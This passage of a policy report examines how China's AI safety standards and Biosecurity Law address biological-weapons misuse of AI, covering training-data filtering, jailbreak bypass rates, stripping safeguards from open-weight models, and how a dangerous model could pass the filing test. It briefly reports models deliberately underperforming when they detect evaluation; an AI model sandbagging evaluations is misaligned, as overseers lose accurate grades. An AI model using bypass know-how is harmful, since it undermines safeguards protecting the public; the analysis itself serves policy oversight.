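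The evidence is weaker for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses harmful to people. Its predictions improved on viruses it had not seen, and it gained a slight ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This took far less material than the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which had little effect. A developer of such a tool could follow TC260's instruction fully and still publish a model whose missing abilities a trained scientist could partly restore.

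All four experiments measured a model's knowledge or predictions. None tested whether filtering stops a person from completing a laboratory task with the model's help, which is the kind of help that matters for uplift.

### What a filter misses and what it costs

To follow item 4.1.2(c), a developer first has to decide which documents are sensitive, and the documents would not be labelled. An ordinary paper on how a virus adapts to a new host may contain a great deal that is useful to an attacker, while a history of a state weapons programme may contain nothing useful. Searching for pathogen names would also flag hospital guidelines, veterinary advice and news reports.

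Even a good filter can remove many harmless documents. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a collection of 100 million documents, it would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, or more than 100 harmless documents for each dangerous one. The developer would lose only about 1% of the collection and might see no change on general tests. But the harmless documents removed would mostly come from medicine and microbiology, because those texts look most like the dangerous ones.

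*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering spares "unrelated" abilities, but this finding doesn't cover the abilities most closely related to the dangerous ones, which hospitals and vaccine makers need. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which reduced the unwanted knowledge just as much and did less damage to the rest. The knowledge they removed was medical, so their experiment also shows that filtering can thoroughly remove useful knowledge.

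A developer could avoid the choice by offering a filtered model to the public and a less filtered one to laboratories it has vetted. TC260 leaves room for this in Section 5.1 of version 1.0, where it proposes requirements on the use of AI by "specific users" and in specific settings. But it does not connect the idea to data exclusion, and a Chinese company that followed only the data measure would have to weaken its model for everyone.

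Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Framework 2.0's warning about "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities," which Sheehan and Singer quote, concerns this route.

A provider could screen its search tool's results with much the same classifier that filtered the training data. In version 3.0, TC260 treats document stores, web pages and agents' memory as places where an attacker might plant false material and make answers less accurate. For biological misuse, the danger is instead that the retrieved document may be accurate.

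Data exclusion works best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, because someone who already has the right documents may only need help understanding them. A trained biologist, for example, can give the model papers containing the information that the filter removed.

### Limits on users while the provider runs the model

When people use a model on the provider's own servers, the provider can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Refusals alone are not reliable. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could bypass safeguards about half the time. This is only a rough guide to how often a user could bypass safeguards by asking directly, because the finding comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides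 instructions in material that the model reads.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten tries would mean about 7% per try and almost 88% over thirty. A provider that noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account after the third would limit the attacker's chance to about 19%, at least until the attacker opened another account. Function limits and monitoring therefore protect much better together than separately, which supports TC260's decision to pair them in Framework 1.0.

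Tracing end use is harder than counting refusals. Export officials can ask who is buying a fermenter, then inspect the site to see whether the machine is there. An AI provider sees only questions and answers, and a student and someone growing bacteria for a weapon might ask in the same words why a culture keeps dying. Many users also reach a model through another company's application, so the developer may see the application's traffic but not the person behind it. The provider can trace behaviour within a conversation, such as a long series of questions that together cover every step of a dangerous process, but not what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

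TC260 concedes part of this problem in version 3.0. It describes the safeguards of closed models, which users can reach only through the provider, as opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and poor at judging the context of a request. Item 4.2.2(a) of version 1.0 depends on that judgement, because it asks providers to set limits according to the user's actual situation. Routine testing of guardrails, which is not yet done everywhere, would show how often they misjudge that situation.

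### What remains after a download

End-use tracing stops working once a developer publishes an open-weight model. Users can run the model on their own computers, so the developer has no account to close and no record of their questions. People also copy the model between websites and publish altered versions under new names. A licence can forbid weapons work, but the developer has no way to learn that someone has broken it. The developer also can't recall the model, and TC260 acknowledges in 3.0 that repairs can't reach every copy of an open-source model.

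Function limits work little better on a downloaded model. A user can delete a filter that runs beside the model and can train away refusals built into it. The authorities would learn from registration who originally developed the model, but not who has it now. Data exclusion is the only one of the four measures that still works after a model is downloaded, because it changes the file itself. It best suits China's leading developers, who publish many of their models, but TC260 did not list it as a measure against the weapons risk in version 1.0.

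TC260's countermeasure for open-source models in version 2.0 is weak. It asks for stronger assessment of how security flaws pass from foundation models and open-source models to the products built on them. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying", although they consider the acknowledgment of the risk significant. The assessment would help a company that unknowingly builds on a faulty model, but it would not address people who deliberately remove safeguards, even though TC260 warned in the same version that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

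TC260 also has reasons to be cautious. Version 1.0 called for making AI technology publicly available under open-source terms, as protection against foreign control of the supply chain. It also requires companies that provide models abroad to comply with export controls, which could restrict the most dangerous releases. However, a file on a public website is immediately available abroad, so strict licensing would end open publication, and Beijing does not seem to want that. Concordia AI's headline on new Chinese export controls on AI in October 2026 described them as "not the end of open weight".

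Keeping a model closed reduces misuse risk mainly for as long as open-weight models lag behind it. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight release, puts the gap at only a few months. If a closed model became able to give real help with a pathogen, an open-weight model could probably do the same within a year, and the closed model's safeguards would then protect much less. Governments could still use the delay to strengthen the screening of DNA orders and laboratory supplies.

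*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular setting, instead of treating openness as a goal in itself. A developer might first offer supervised access, test what the model can do after someone has stripped its safeguards, and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. Some Chinese practice may be moving this way. Concordia AI reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The testing guidelines for developers in 1.0 call for regular evaluations, varied test data and detailed reports, but they do not ask anyone to test the model as an attacker might modify it, which is the most important version to test when the weights are open.

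### How much protection does a given model need?

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to the grade. In 2.0, according to SESEC, it listed three factors for judging a risk: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The risk is then rated low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. TC260 kept the three factors in 3.0 and put the grading principles in their own appendix. Measures are supposed to match the grade, so the grade determines how much a developer should do.

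Sheehan and Singer called the 2.0 scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it. Until they do, developers have to interpret the three factors themselves.

A general chatbot with 50 million users might answer virology questions as well as an expert, explain experimental problems clearly, and refuse obvious requests for weapons. Each factor can support more than one grade for such a chatbot.

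| Factor | Case for a low grade | Case for a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Ordinary conversation, with no control over machines, patients or public services | Advice on experiments with dangerous pathogens |
| Level of intelligence | It answers questions and takes no action of its own | Expert knowledge across many subjects, including virology |
| Scale of use | Very few users ask about virology | 50 million people could ask |

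The scenario is the hardest of the three factors to settle. If it means what the provider built the product for, the chatbot belongs with other everyday assistants. If it means the worst thing a user might do, nearly every capable chatbot would reach the highest level, and the scheme would no longer distinguish between them. A regulator needs some way to judge how likely the worst use is and how much the model adds to it (its uplift), but none of the three factors measures uplift.

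Scale can be a misleading measure of biological risk, though it makes sense for risks that grow with the number of users, such as false news or emotional dependence. A biological attack takes only one capable user, and a model with a thousand users could provide the help. A more popular model is more likely to have such a person among its users, but the harm that person could do is the same. For an open-weight model, nobody knows the number of users.

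A specialised protein-design tool would probably score lower than the chatbot on all three factors, because it is used in research, has narrow intelligence and serves a few thousand scientists. But it might give a trained microbiologist with hostile aims more help than the chatbot could.

The level of intelligence is the criterion most relevant to biological misuse, but a general measure of it would not distinguish a model that is strong in virology from one that is strong in mathematics. Western AI laboratories address this by setting biology-specific capability thresholds. Any measure would also depend on accurate test results. TC260 reports in version 3.0 that some models have deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being evaluated, in order to get a more favourable result. A chatbot that did this on virology questions would receive a lower grade than it should.

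The scheme also doesn't specify who should grade a system. Health authorities are the obvious regulator for a hospital's diagnostic system. A general chatbot belongs to no sector, so the CAC would most naturally grade it. The officials who understand pathogens work elsewhere, and they have no evident role in grading a chatbot under TC260's three factors.

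## Do the standards that companies are tested against cover biological weapons?

The standard behind China's filing procedure, GB/T 45654-2025, does not mention biological weapons. It lists 31 risks, none of which concerns weapons. TC260 mentioned biological weapons in a sentence of the document that preceded the standard, but that sentence was never part of the test.

### The clause that disappeared

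In chapter 4 of its technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), TC260 told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It asked them to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and told them to focus on the possibility that people would use generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons".

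TC260 published the filing document six months before version 1.0 of the Framework, so the document raised the subject first. Its list of weapons leaves out nuclear weapons and missiles, which the Framework includes.

The clause uses "shall," which TC260 reserves for requirements. But the clause is in chapter 4, which contains general provisions, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. For each provision in those chapters, the provider records whether it conforms and attaches evidence. A provider could therefore complete the assessment and sign the report without writing anything about biological weapons.

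On 17 May 2024, less than three months after publishing TC260-003, TC260 released a draft national standard to replace it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024). The draft removed the clause, and with it all the long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and weapons. Chapter 4 became an "Overview" that presented the standard as a baseline for problems generative AI services already have, in areas such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Filings were still assessed against TC260-003 until November 2025, so the clause applied to providers for about 20 months.

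The same two agencies' final text is GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It has no overview chapter, and its short introduction describes new "cybersecurity risks and challenges". In the full English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the words "weapon" and "biological" do not appear in the chapters, the list of risks, the 25 pages of assessment methods in Appendix B or the references. The references are a terminology standard, two companion standards, a guide on labelling and the Interim Measures.

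One companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers the security of training data, so a rule like the Framework's instruction to keep weapons data out of training would naturally belong there. However, the filing standard makes GB/T 45652 optional (providers "may" use it alongside), and a weapons-data rule in GB/T 45652 would not change the filing standard's own pass marks.

### How the test works

The main test is a set of questions for the model. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

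| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, and obscenity | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
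| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It could use some of them for biological weapons, but the standard does not require it to.

Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 for a second check with keywords or a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

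Two smaller tests measure refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

These tests reflect a rule in the body of the standard. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, which mainly means the first four groups in the table, and it must answer all other questions. The rule limits how evasive a chatbot can be, since the questions it should answer include ones on Chinese history, the political system and ethnic groups.

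Under the same rule, the model has to refuse a blunt request for help with a biological attack, because the request is obviously extreme. But it has to answer a question about why a bacterial culture keeps dying, even if the user is growing the bacteria for a weapon, because the question is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to get illegal content.

The refusal test would hardly penalise a provider for making its model more cautious about pathogens, though. Health is one of the subjects the model should not avoid, but a bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on it. If the model refused all 20 and answered everything else, its refusal rate would be about 4%, which is within the limit.

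The checks on training data have the same gap. Providers must filter out illegal and unhealthy information and avoid any source in which it makes up more than 5% of the content. They then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. An ordinary paper on how a virus spreads contains no illegal or unhealthy information in this sense, so it would stay in the training set.

### Could any of the 31 risks include weapons?

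A strict provider could fit weapons under several of the risks.

Tests for "promotion of terrorism or extremism" may not cover biological weapons, although this looks like the most relevant risk because TC260 had terrorist users in mind in Framework 2.0. Laboratory instructions don't promote anything, so someone writing questions for this risk would more naturally ask the model to praise an attack or write a recruitment leaflet. They could write the minimum of 50 questions without mentioning biology.

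"Endangering national security" is broad enough to cover a weapon of mass destruction, but someone writing test questions is likely to read it as a rule about political content, because the same entry covers harm to the national interest and to China's image and is listed with subversion and separatism in a group about socialist core values.

"Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" fits the harm better. It belongs to the group on individual rights, together with defamation and misuse of a person's likeness. It requires only 20 test questions. Advice on poisoning a relative would clearly count. An explanation of how to grow a pathogen might also count, although it does not identify a victim.

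The entry that best fits biological weapons in legal terms is the catch-all, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". China's Criminal Law makes it an offence to teach people how to commit crimes, and a provider could reasonably treat step-by-step help with a biological weapon as such teaching. But the entry would also have to cover everything else that Chinese law forbids and the list leaves out, such as drug sales and gambling, and 50 questions are too few to cover all of that thoroughly.

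All of these readings are reasonable, and a regulator could adopt any of them without changing the standard. Until one does, each provider chooses its own reading, so two companies with equally dangerous models could report different scores because only one counted weapons as a risk.

The last group of risks consists of grossly wrong content and content that cannot help the user. In a medical information service, a vague or mistaken reply about a pathogen could therefore count as a failure, while an accurate, detailed and more dangerous one would not, unless the provider also counted it under another risk.

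### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a provider does more than the standard requires by including 100 questions about biological weapons, twice the minimum for any listed risk, in its bank of 2,000 and counting every dangerous answer as a failure. Its model gives dangerous help on all 100 but fails only 4% of the other 1,900.

The manual check uses a random sample of 1,000 questions, half the bank, which would contain about 50 of the weapons questions. If the model fails all 50, plus 4% of the other 950 (38 questions), it fails 88 in total and scores 91.2%, above the 90% pass mark. The exact count depends on the questions drawn, but the model would pass roughly 98 times out of 100.

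The provider also puts 10 weapons questions into its bank of 500 that the model should refuse. A sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and the model answers them all. If it also wrongly answers 2% of the other questions, or about six more, it has still refused about 288 of the 300. That is 96%, which is above the 95% pass mark.

| Test | Questions drawn | On biological weapons | Failures on those | Other failures | Score | Pass mark |
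|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 38 | 91.2% | At least 90% |
| Refuses what it should | 300 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 96% | At least 95% |
| Answers what it should | 300 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2% refused | At most 5% refused |

Most providers have no reason to write 100 questions on a subject that the standard leaves out. If the question bank had no such questions, the same model would score about 96% on safe answers and 98% on refusals, and the report would not show the problem.

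The example is a worst case, because developers normally train their models to refuse blunt requests for weapons. The second check might also catch some of the dangerous answers if the provider had included weapons terms in its keyword library. The library must hold at least 10,000 entries, but the required quotas cover only the first two groups of risks.

The weakness comes from using a single average for every kind of harm. A 90% pass mark is tolerable for rude or biased answers, because each one does limited damage and the provider can correct the model later. With a weapon, one good answer to one user may be enough to cause serious harm. TC260 could fix much of this by listing weapons as a separate risk with its own pass mark. The model in the example would score zero on that risk. The test would still measure only whether the model refuses, not how much its answers would help someone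 make a weapon.

Monitoring after launch could catch some of what the test misses. Providers must scan what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. TC260-003 set the threshold at three such entries in a row or five in a day, whereas the final standard lets each provider choose its own number. But a provider that never listed weapons as a risk would have little reason to scan for them, so monitoring can miss them just as the test can.

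### What TC260 has drafted since

TC260's January 2025 draft plan for standards, AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), covers three kinds of inherent risk (in models and algorithms, in data and in systems) and four kinds of risk from use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical), according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). An annex matches these risks to the Framework. Framework 1.0 put weapons in its "real-world" group, which is probably what SESEC translates as "physical", so weapons seem to have fallen under one of the plan's categories.

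TC260 had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI, one technical document and three guides, and was working on eight more items. The plan sorts the standards by function. The types include basic standards, security management, key technologies, and testing and evaluation, according to MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025). A test for weapons knowledge would belong under testing and evaluation.

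In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists its four stages as preparation, early warning, incident handling and review. The guide uses a national standard to sort incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, among other types. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the guide "only briefly references frontier risks". A provider that discovered a user getting real help with a pathogen would probably have to log it as a content incident, the same category as false news.

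The grading standard for which TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 has the most potential to cover biological weapons. The committee released a draft for comment on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing (2026), a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, developers and operators classify an application by its scenario, the task it performs and its level of intelligence. They then judge how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assign one of five levels from low to "extraordinarily major". If the levels differ, the strictest applies.

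This would suit biological misuse better than the scheme in the Framework, because severity counts directly and the number of users is no longer one of the three dimensions. A chatbot's harmlessness in most respects could not offset one extreme danger, as it can in the filing test. But the result would still depend on how the standard combines a small probability with an enormous harm. An appendix lists risks in five domains, and weapons would most naturally fall under the physical world domain.

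The draft covers applications, so a developer that publishes a model without running a service might have nothing to grade. It is also far from taking effect, with comments open until 13 September 2027, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) also gives.

When TC260 reorganised its work on AI in spring 2026, it set up a working group on AI security, WG9, with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, AI Safety in China (2026) reported.

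Little of this has reached the list of projects. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the titles of the projects that WG9 discussed that week. They cover government use of large models, human-like chatbots, agents, code generation, training data, the detection of AI-generated content, the maturity of a company's security, the grading of applications, and minors. None of the titles mentions frontier models, catastrophic risk or weapons. The proposed guidelines on building a secure training corpus, the text from which a model learns, could include a rule on weapons data.

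TC260 announced six similar priorities on 4 April: grading, security maturity, human-like services, agents, guardrails, and data security with personal information. Guardrails are the filters and refusals that stop a model from giving harmful answers, so a standard on them could set requirements for biology. WG9 met again in May and discussed 16 proposed standards with more than 350 representatives, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026) lists the five drafts that TC260 released for comment in June, and the only one on AI concerns minors.

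Two of the current projects will be mandatory, which would give them more force than the filing standard. One covers human-like services, and WG9's leaders expect its approval in April 2027. The other covers agents, and its provisions include identity checks, limits on the tools an agent can call, activity logs, emergency shutdown and human intervention before high-risk operations. The logs could help investigators trace someone who used an agent to order laboratory supplies. Human intervention would not help much if the person approving the operation were also planning the attack.

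A TC260 report on agents proposes eight more standards. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) found that the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use.

Formal standards on AI and biological threats are new in the United States too. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials and researchers to join new work on frontier AI standards, and named biological threats as one of the concerns (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

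### Why the standard leaves weapons out

TC260 has not explained why it dropped the clause. Analysts of Chinese AI policy offer some general reasons, and the texts suggest others.

One general reason is the priority that, according to Sheehan and Singer, China's binding AI rules give to controlling political content. CSET's editors similarly considered the May 2024 draft mainly an effort to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The question bank has the same emphasis. The first group of risks, which contains the political ones, makes up about a quarter of the list but more than a third of the minimum questions. This priority explains why the test has no weapons category, but not why the drafters deleted an existing sentence that required almost nothing of providers.

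The deletion may have been part of a general clean-up. In the same draft, TC260 removed the rule that a provider building on another company's model must use one that has completed filing, the ban on training with information that the authorities have blocked, and the requirement for three senior people to sign the assessment. The ban on blocked information directly served content control, so the drafters were not just cutting topics that mattered less to the party. Standards writers also tend to prefer requirements that someone can check, and "pay close attention" is hard to check. But the final standard keeps other vague duties, such as using technical measures to make answers more helpful, with no target set.

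TC260 may also have decided that the subject belonged in the Framework, which it published four months after the draft. That would fit a 2025 account by Geopolitechs, which says the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the Framework. Weapons would then be one of the topics that officials want to signal concern about without regulating yet. The CAC has since joined other agencies in issuing binding rules on human-like services, so it can act quickly on a risk it considers pressing, but so far it has not done so for biological weapons.

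Testing for biological risks is also difficult. Sheehan and Singer consider the science of measuring AI risks immature everywhere, and China's system for evaluating frontier risks less developed than that of the United States. A provider can write 50 questions about discrimination in an afternoon and have ordinary staff judge the answers, but it needs specialists to write questions on pathogens and recognise dangerous answers. The question bank would also be sensitive. These are reasons for a qualified institute to run a central test, instead of more than a thousand providers each designing their own.

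The drafting team for GB/T 45654-2025 would have struggled to write such a test. Its roughly 40 organisations included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no public health or biosecurity body. Many of the companies also have to pass the standard's test, so they had little reason to ask for a harder one.

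The omission probably affects what companies do. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation instead of a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Such a laboratory will prepare its models for the 31 risks on the list, and any work it does on biology will be voluntary.

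## How does China's biosecurity law handle misuse, and does it reach AI?

China's main binding rules on biological weapons are in the Biosecurity Law, which is separate from the country's AI rules and does not mention AI. The law prohibits anyone from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, and from helping others acquire them. Its detailed controls cover pathogens, equipment, laboratories and researchers. Someone in China who tried to act on dangerous advice from a chatbot would probably break several of the law's provisions, but few of those provisions apply to the company that runs the chatbot.

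### What "biosecurity" covers

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020. It took effect on 15 April 2021, and the current text dates from 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's page *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The 2024 amendment changed only Articles 54, 56, 57 and 80, which concern human genetic resources.

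The Chinese term for biosecurity, *shengwu anquan*, covers preventing both laboratory accidents and theft or attack, which English speakers often separate into "biosafety" and "biosecurity". Under Article 2, the law covers outbreaks of disease in people, animals and plants, biotechnology research, and laboratories that handle pathogens. It also covers human genetic resources (tissue samples and the data that come from them), invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Liang, Huang and colleagues call it China's first comprehensive law on the subject in *Significance of and outlook for the Biosecurity Law* (2021).

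Article 3 makes biosecurity part of national security under the "overall national security" doctrine, which Xi Jinping introduced in 2014 to treat fields such as the economy, technology and the environment as security matters alongside defence. This broad view of security explains why one law covers both invasive plants and anthrax attacks. Officials must also balance security with development under Article 3, and Article 5 commits the state to supporting the biotechnology industry.

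Misuse was one of the drafters' concerns from the start. Gao Hucheng, who chaired the drafting committee, presented the first draft in October 2019 in a speech reprinted in the Standing Committee's official gazette (2020). Gao listed the misuse of biotechnology as a threat, next to bioterrorism and laboratory leaks, and said that Chinese law had no suitable penalties for recent cases. Gao did not name them, but the best-known was that of He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in November 2018. The drafters were therefore probably thinking of trained scientists who broke ethical limits, and they wrote the law before chatbots could explain laboratory work to novices.

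### Who is in charge

Article 10 gives overall authority to the Communist Party's central body for national security, which Xi chairs. Article 11 sets up a National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism under that body and names as members the departments for health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, along with military bodies. The Chinese text has a word meaning "and others" after the civilian departments, which the official English translation, the NPCSC's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), leaves out. The CAC, which is not named, could therefore probably join without a change in the law. Likewise, no public health or biosecurity institution led the drafting of TC260's Framework.

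The mechanism runs the national system for monitoring biological risks and regularly assesses them. Under Article 15, the responsible departments must also promptly assess any risk revealed by monitoring or a report from the public. Article 18 requires the State Council and its departments to publish and update lists of materials, equipment, technologies and activities that matter for biosecurity, and Article 20 lets departments review any major biological activity that could affect national security. Under Article 26, inspectors can enter premises, question people, copy records and seize equipment. These powers are broad enough to cover a company that develops AI for biology, if a department decides its work poses a biological risk.

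### How the law controls research

Article 34 bans biotechnology research that endangers public health, damages biological resources or harms ecosystems. Article 36 sorts permitted research into high, medium and low risk tiers, according to how much harm an activity could do to public health, industry, agriculture or the environment. The departments of science, health and agriculture write the criteria and the lists of activities in each tier.

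Researchers classify their own work by risk tier, and Article 37 requires them to monitor it for changes in risk. Under Article 38, only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk work. They must first obtain approval or file a record with the authorities, and must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. A high tier therefore has legal consequences, unlike a high grade under TC260's Framework.

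Legislators introduced the three tiers in the second draft, in April 2020, after some members warned that biotechnology could be misused. But the criteria cover the damage an activity could do, not who might want its results. A laboratory could use harmless fragments of a virus to study how it adapts to human cells. The work would pose little physical danger, but the published findings could still be useful to an attacker.

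The controls on materials are stricter. Buyers must register purchases of listed equipment and "special biological factors", such as certain pathogens, so that officials can trace them. Article 39 bars individuals from buying or holding these items, and Article 44 bars them from setting up a pathogen laboratory or experimenting with pathogens. A novice who followed a chatbot's instructions at home would therefore break the law early on, even if no one could prove they intended to make a weapon.

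### The chapter on weapons and terrorism

Five of the law's 88 articles deal with bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 61 prohibits developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also prohibits inciting, financing or assisting others to obtain them "in any way".

Article 85 defines a biological weapon almost exactly as the Biological Weapons Convention does. It covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, if their type and quantity are not justified for prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also covers equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A bacterial culture that is lawful in a vaccine plant can therefore be a weapon if a terrorist holds it. A toxin designed with an AI model would fall under the definition if it had no peaceful justification, because the method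 of production does not matter. The model itself would not, because it is neither a biological agent nor a device for delivering one.

The definition of bioterrorism is narrower. It requires a deliberate attack with pathogens or toxins that harms people, animals or plants, causes panic and is meant to achieve a political goal. Releasing a pathogen for personal revenge would not meet that definition, although the ban on biological weapons would still apply.

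Article 62 instructs government departments to list the organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that people could use for bioterrorism or weapons, and to supervise them. Article 63 adds monitoring of how people import, acquire, make and transfer such items. Because the list covers technology, a department could in principle add a type of biological AI model to it. The remaining articles cover the response to an attack and the disposal of biological weapons left in China by past wars.

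### The penalties

The table shows the penalties most relevant to misuse.

| Violation | Article | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology research or applications that the state prohibits | 74 | 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million; managers can face a ban from such work for 10 years to life |
| Breaking the safety rules for biotechnology research | 75 | Warning and a possible fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan; 200,000 to 2 million for refusing to correct the problem or causing serious consequences |
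| Pathogen experiments at the wrong level of laboratory, or without approval | 76 | Warning, and destruction or surrender of the pathogens; dismissal of managers if serious consequences follow |
| Individuals who buy listed items or experiment with pathogens | 78 | Warning and a possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Making biological weapons or helping others to obtain them | 61 | No administrative penalty of its own; criminal law applies |

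The official English version of Article 75 repeats the lower range by mistake where the Chinese text sets the higher one.

The law's most serious prohibition carries no fine. The first draft included criminal penalties, but legislators removed them in 2020 to keep all crimes in the Criminal Law, which they planned to amend to cover biological crimes. The amendment took effect in March 2021 and created offences for smuggling human genetic resources, implanting gene-edited embryos and illegally introducing invasive species, but none specifically for biological weapons. Prosecutors can still use older offences, such as making or storing pathogens in a way that endangers public safety, spreading them, or preparing a terrorist attack.

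### Export controls

The NPCSC passed the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) on the same day as the Biosecurity Law. It covers goods, technologies and services, along with related technical data. The State Council's detailed regulation on dual-use items followed in December 2024. It replaced separate rules on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related exports, according to CSET's English translation, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). The 2002 biological rules already covered gifts, exchanges and technical services as well as sales.

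The regulation applies particularly to items that could help someone design, develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. "Export" includes trade, donations, cooperation and providing an item to a foreign person or organisation. An exporter needs a licence from the Ministry of Commerce for anything on the control list. The most basic licence covers one product for one end user and lasts up to a year. The applicant must show who will use the product and for what, and the ministry normally decides within 45 working days.

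The current list contains about 700 items. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade security, found that the ministry had reorganised existing controls in November 2024 and added essentially nothing new. The biological entries therefore probably date from before AI models could design proteins. With the State Council's approval, the ministry can also impose a temporary control on an unlisted item for up to two years and extend it twice, for a total of up to six years. The Export Control Law also requires exporters to seek a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that someone might use it for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

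Chinese officials connect these rules to treaty commitments. Zhang Hui (2024), in an opinion article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, presented the regulation as a way to carry out obligations under the conventions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department includes the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law in its published list of China's non-proliferation and export control laws, so its officials seem to accept that preventing the spread of weapons also involves controlling information.

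### Ethics review and gene synthesis

The Biosecurity Law's drafters disagreed about how far to regulate research ethics. Most departments and experts they consulted advised caution about ethics reviews, according to the gazette. Under the final text, all biotechnology researchers are expected to follow ethical principles, but Article 40 requires a formal review only for clinical studies of new medical technologies.

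The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies extended the ethics review requirement in trial measures that took effect in December 2023. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The most sensitive projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include creating new species that could greatly affect people or ecosystems, and developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The measures therefore apply the same procedure to biology and AI, but the list of projects needing a second review treats them as separate fields and has no entry for AI systems that design organisms. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released separate draft ethics measures for AI in August 2025.

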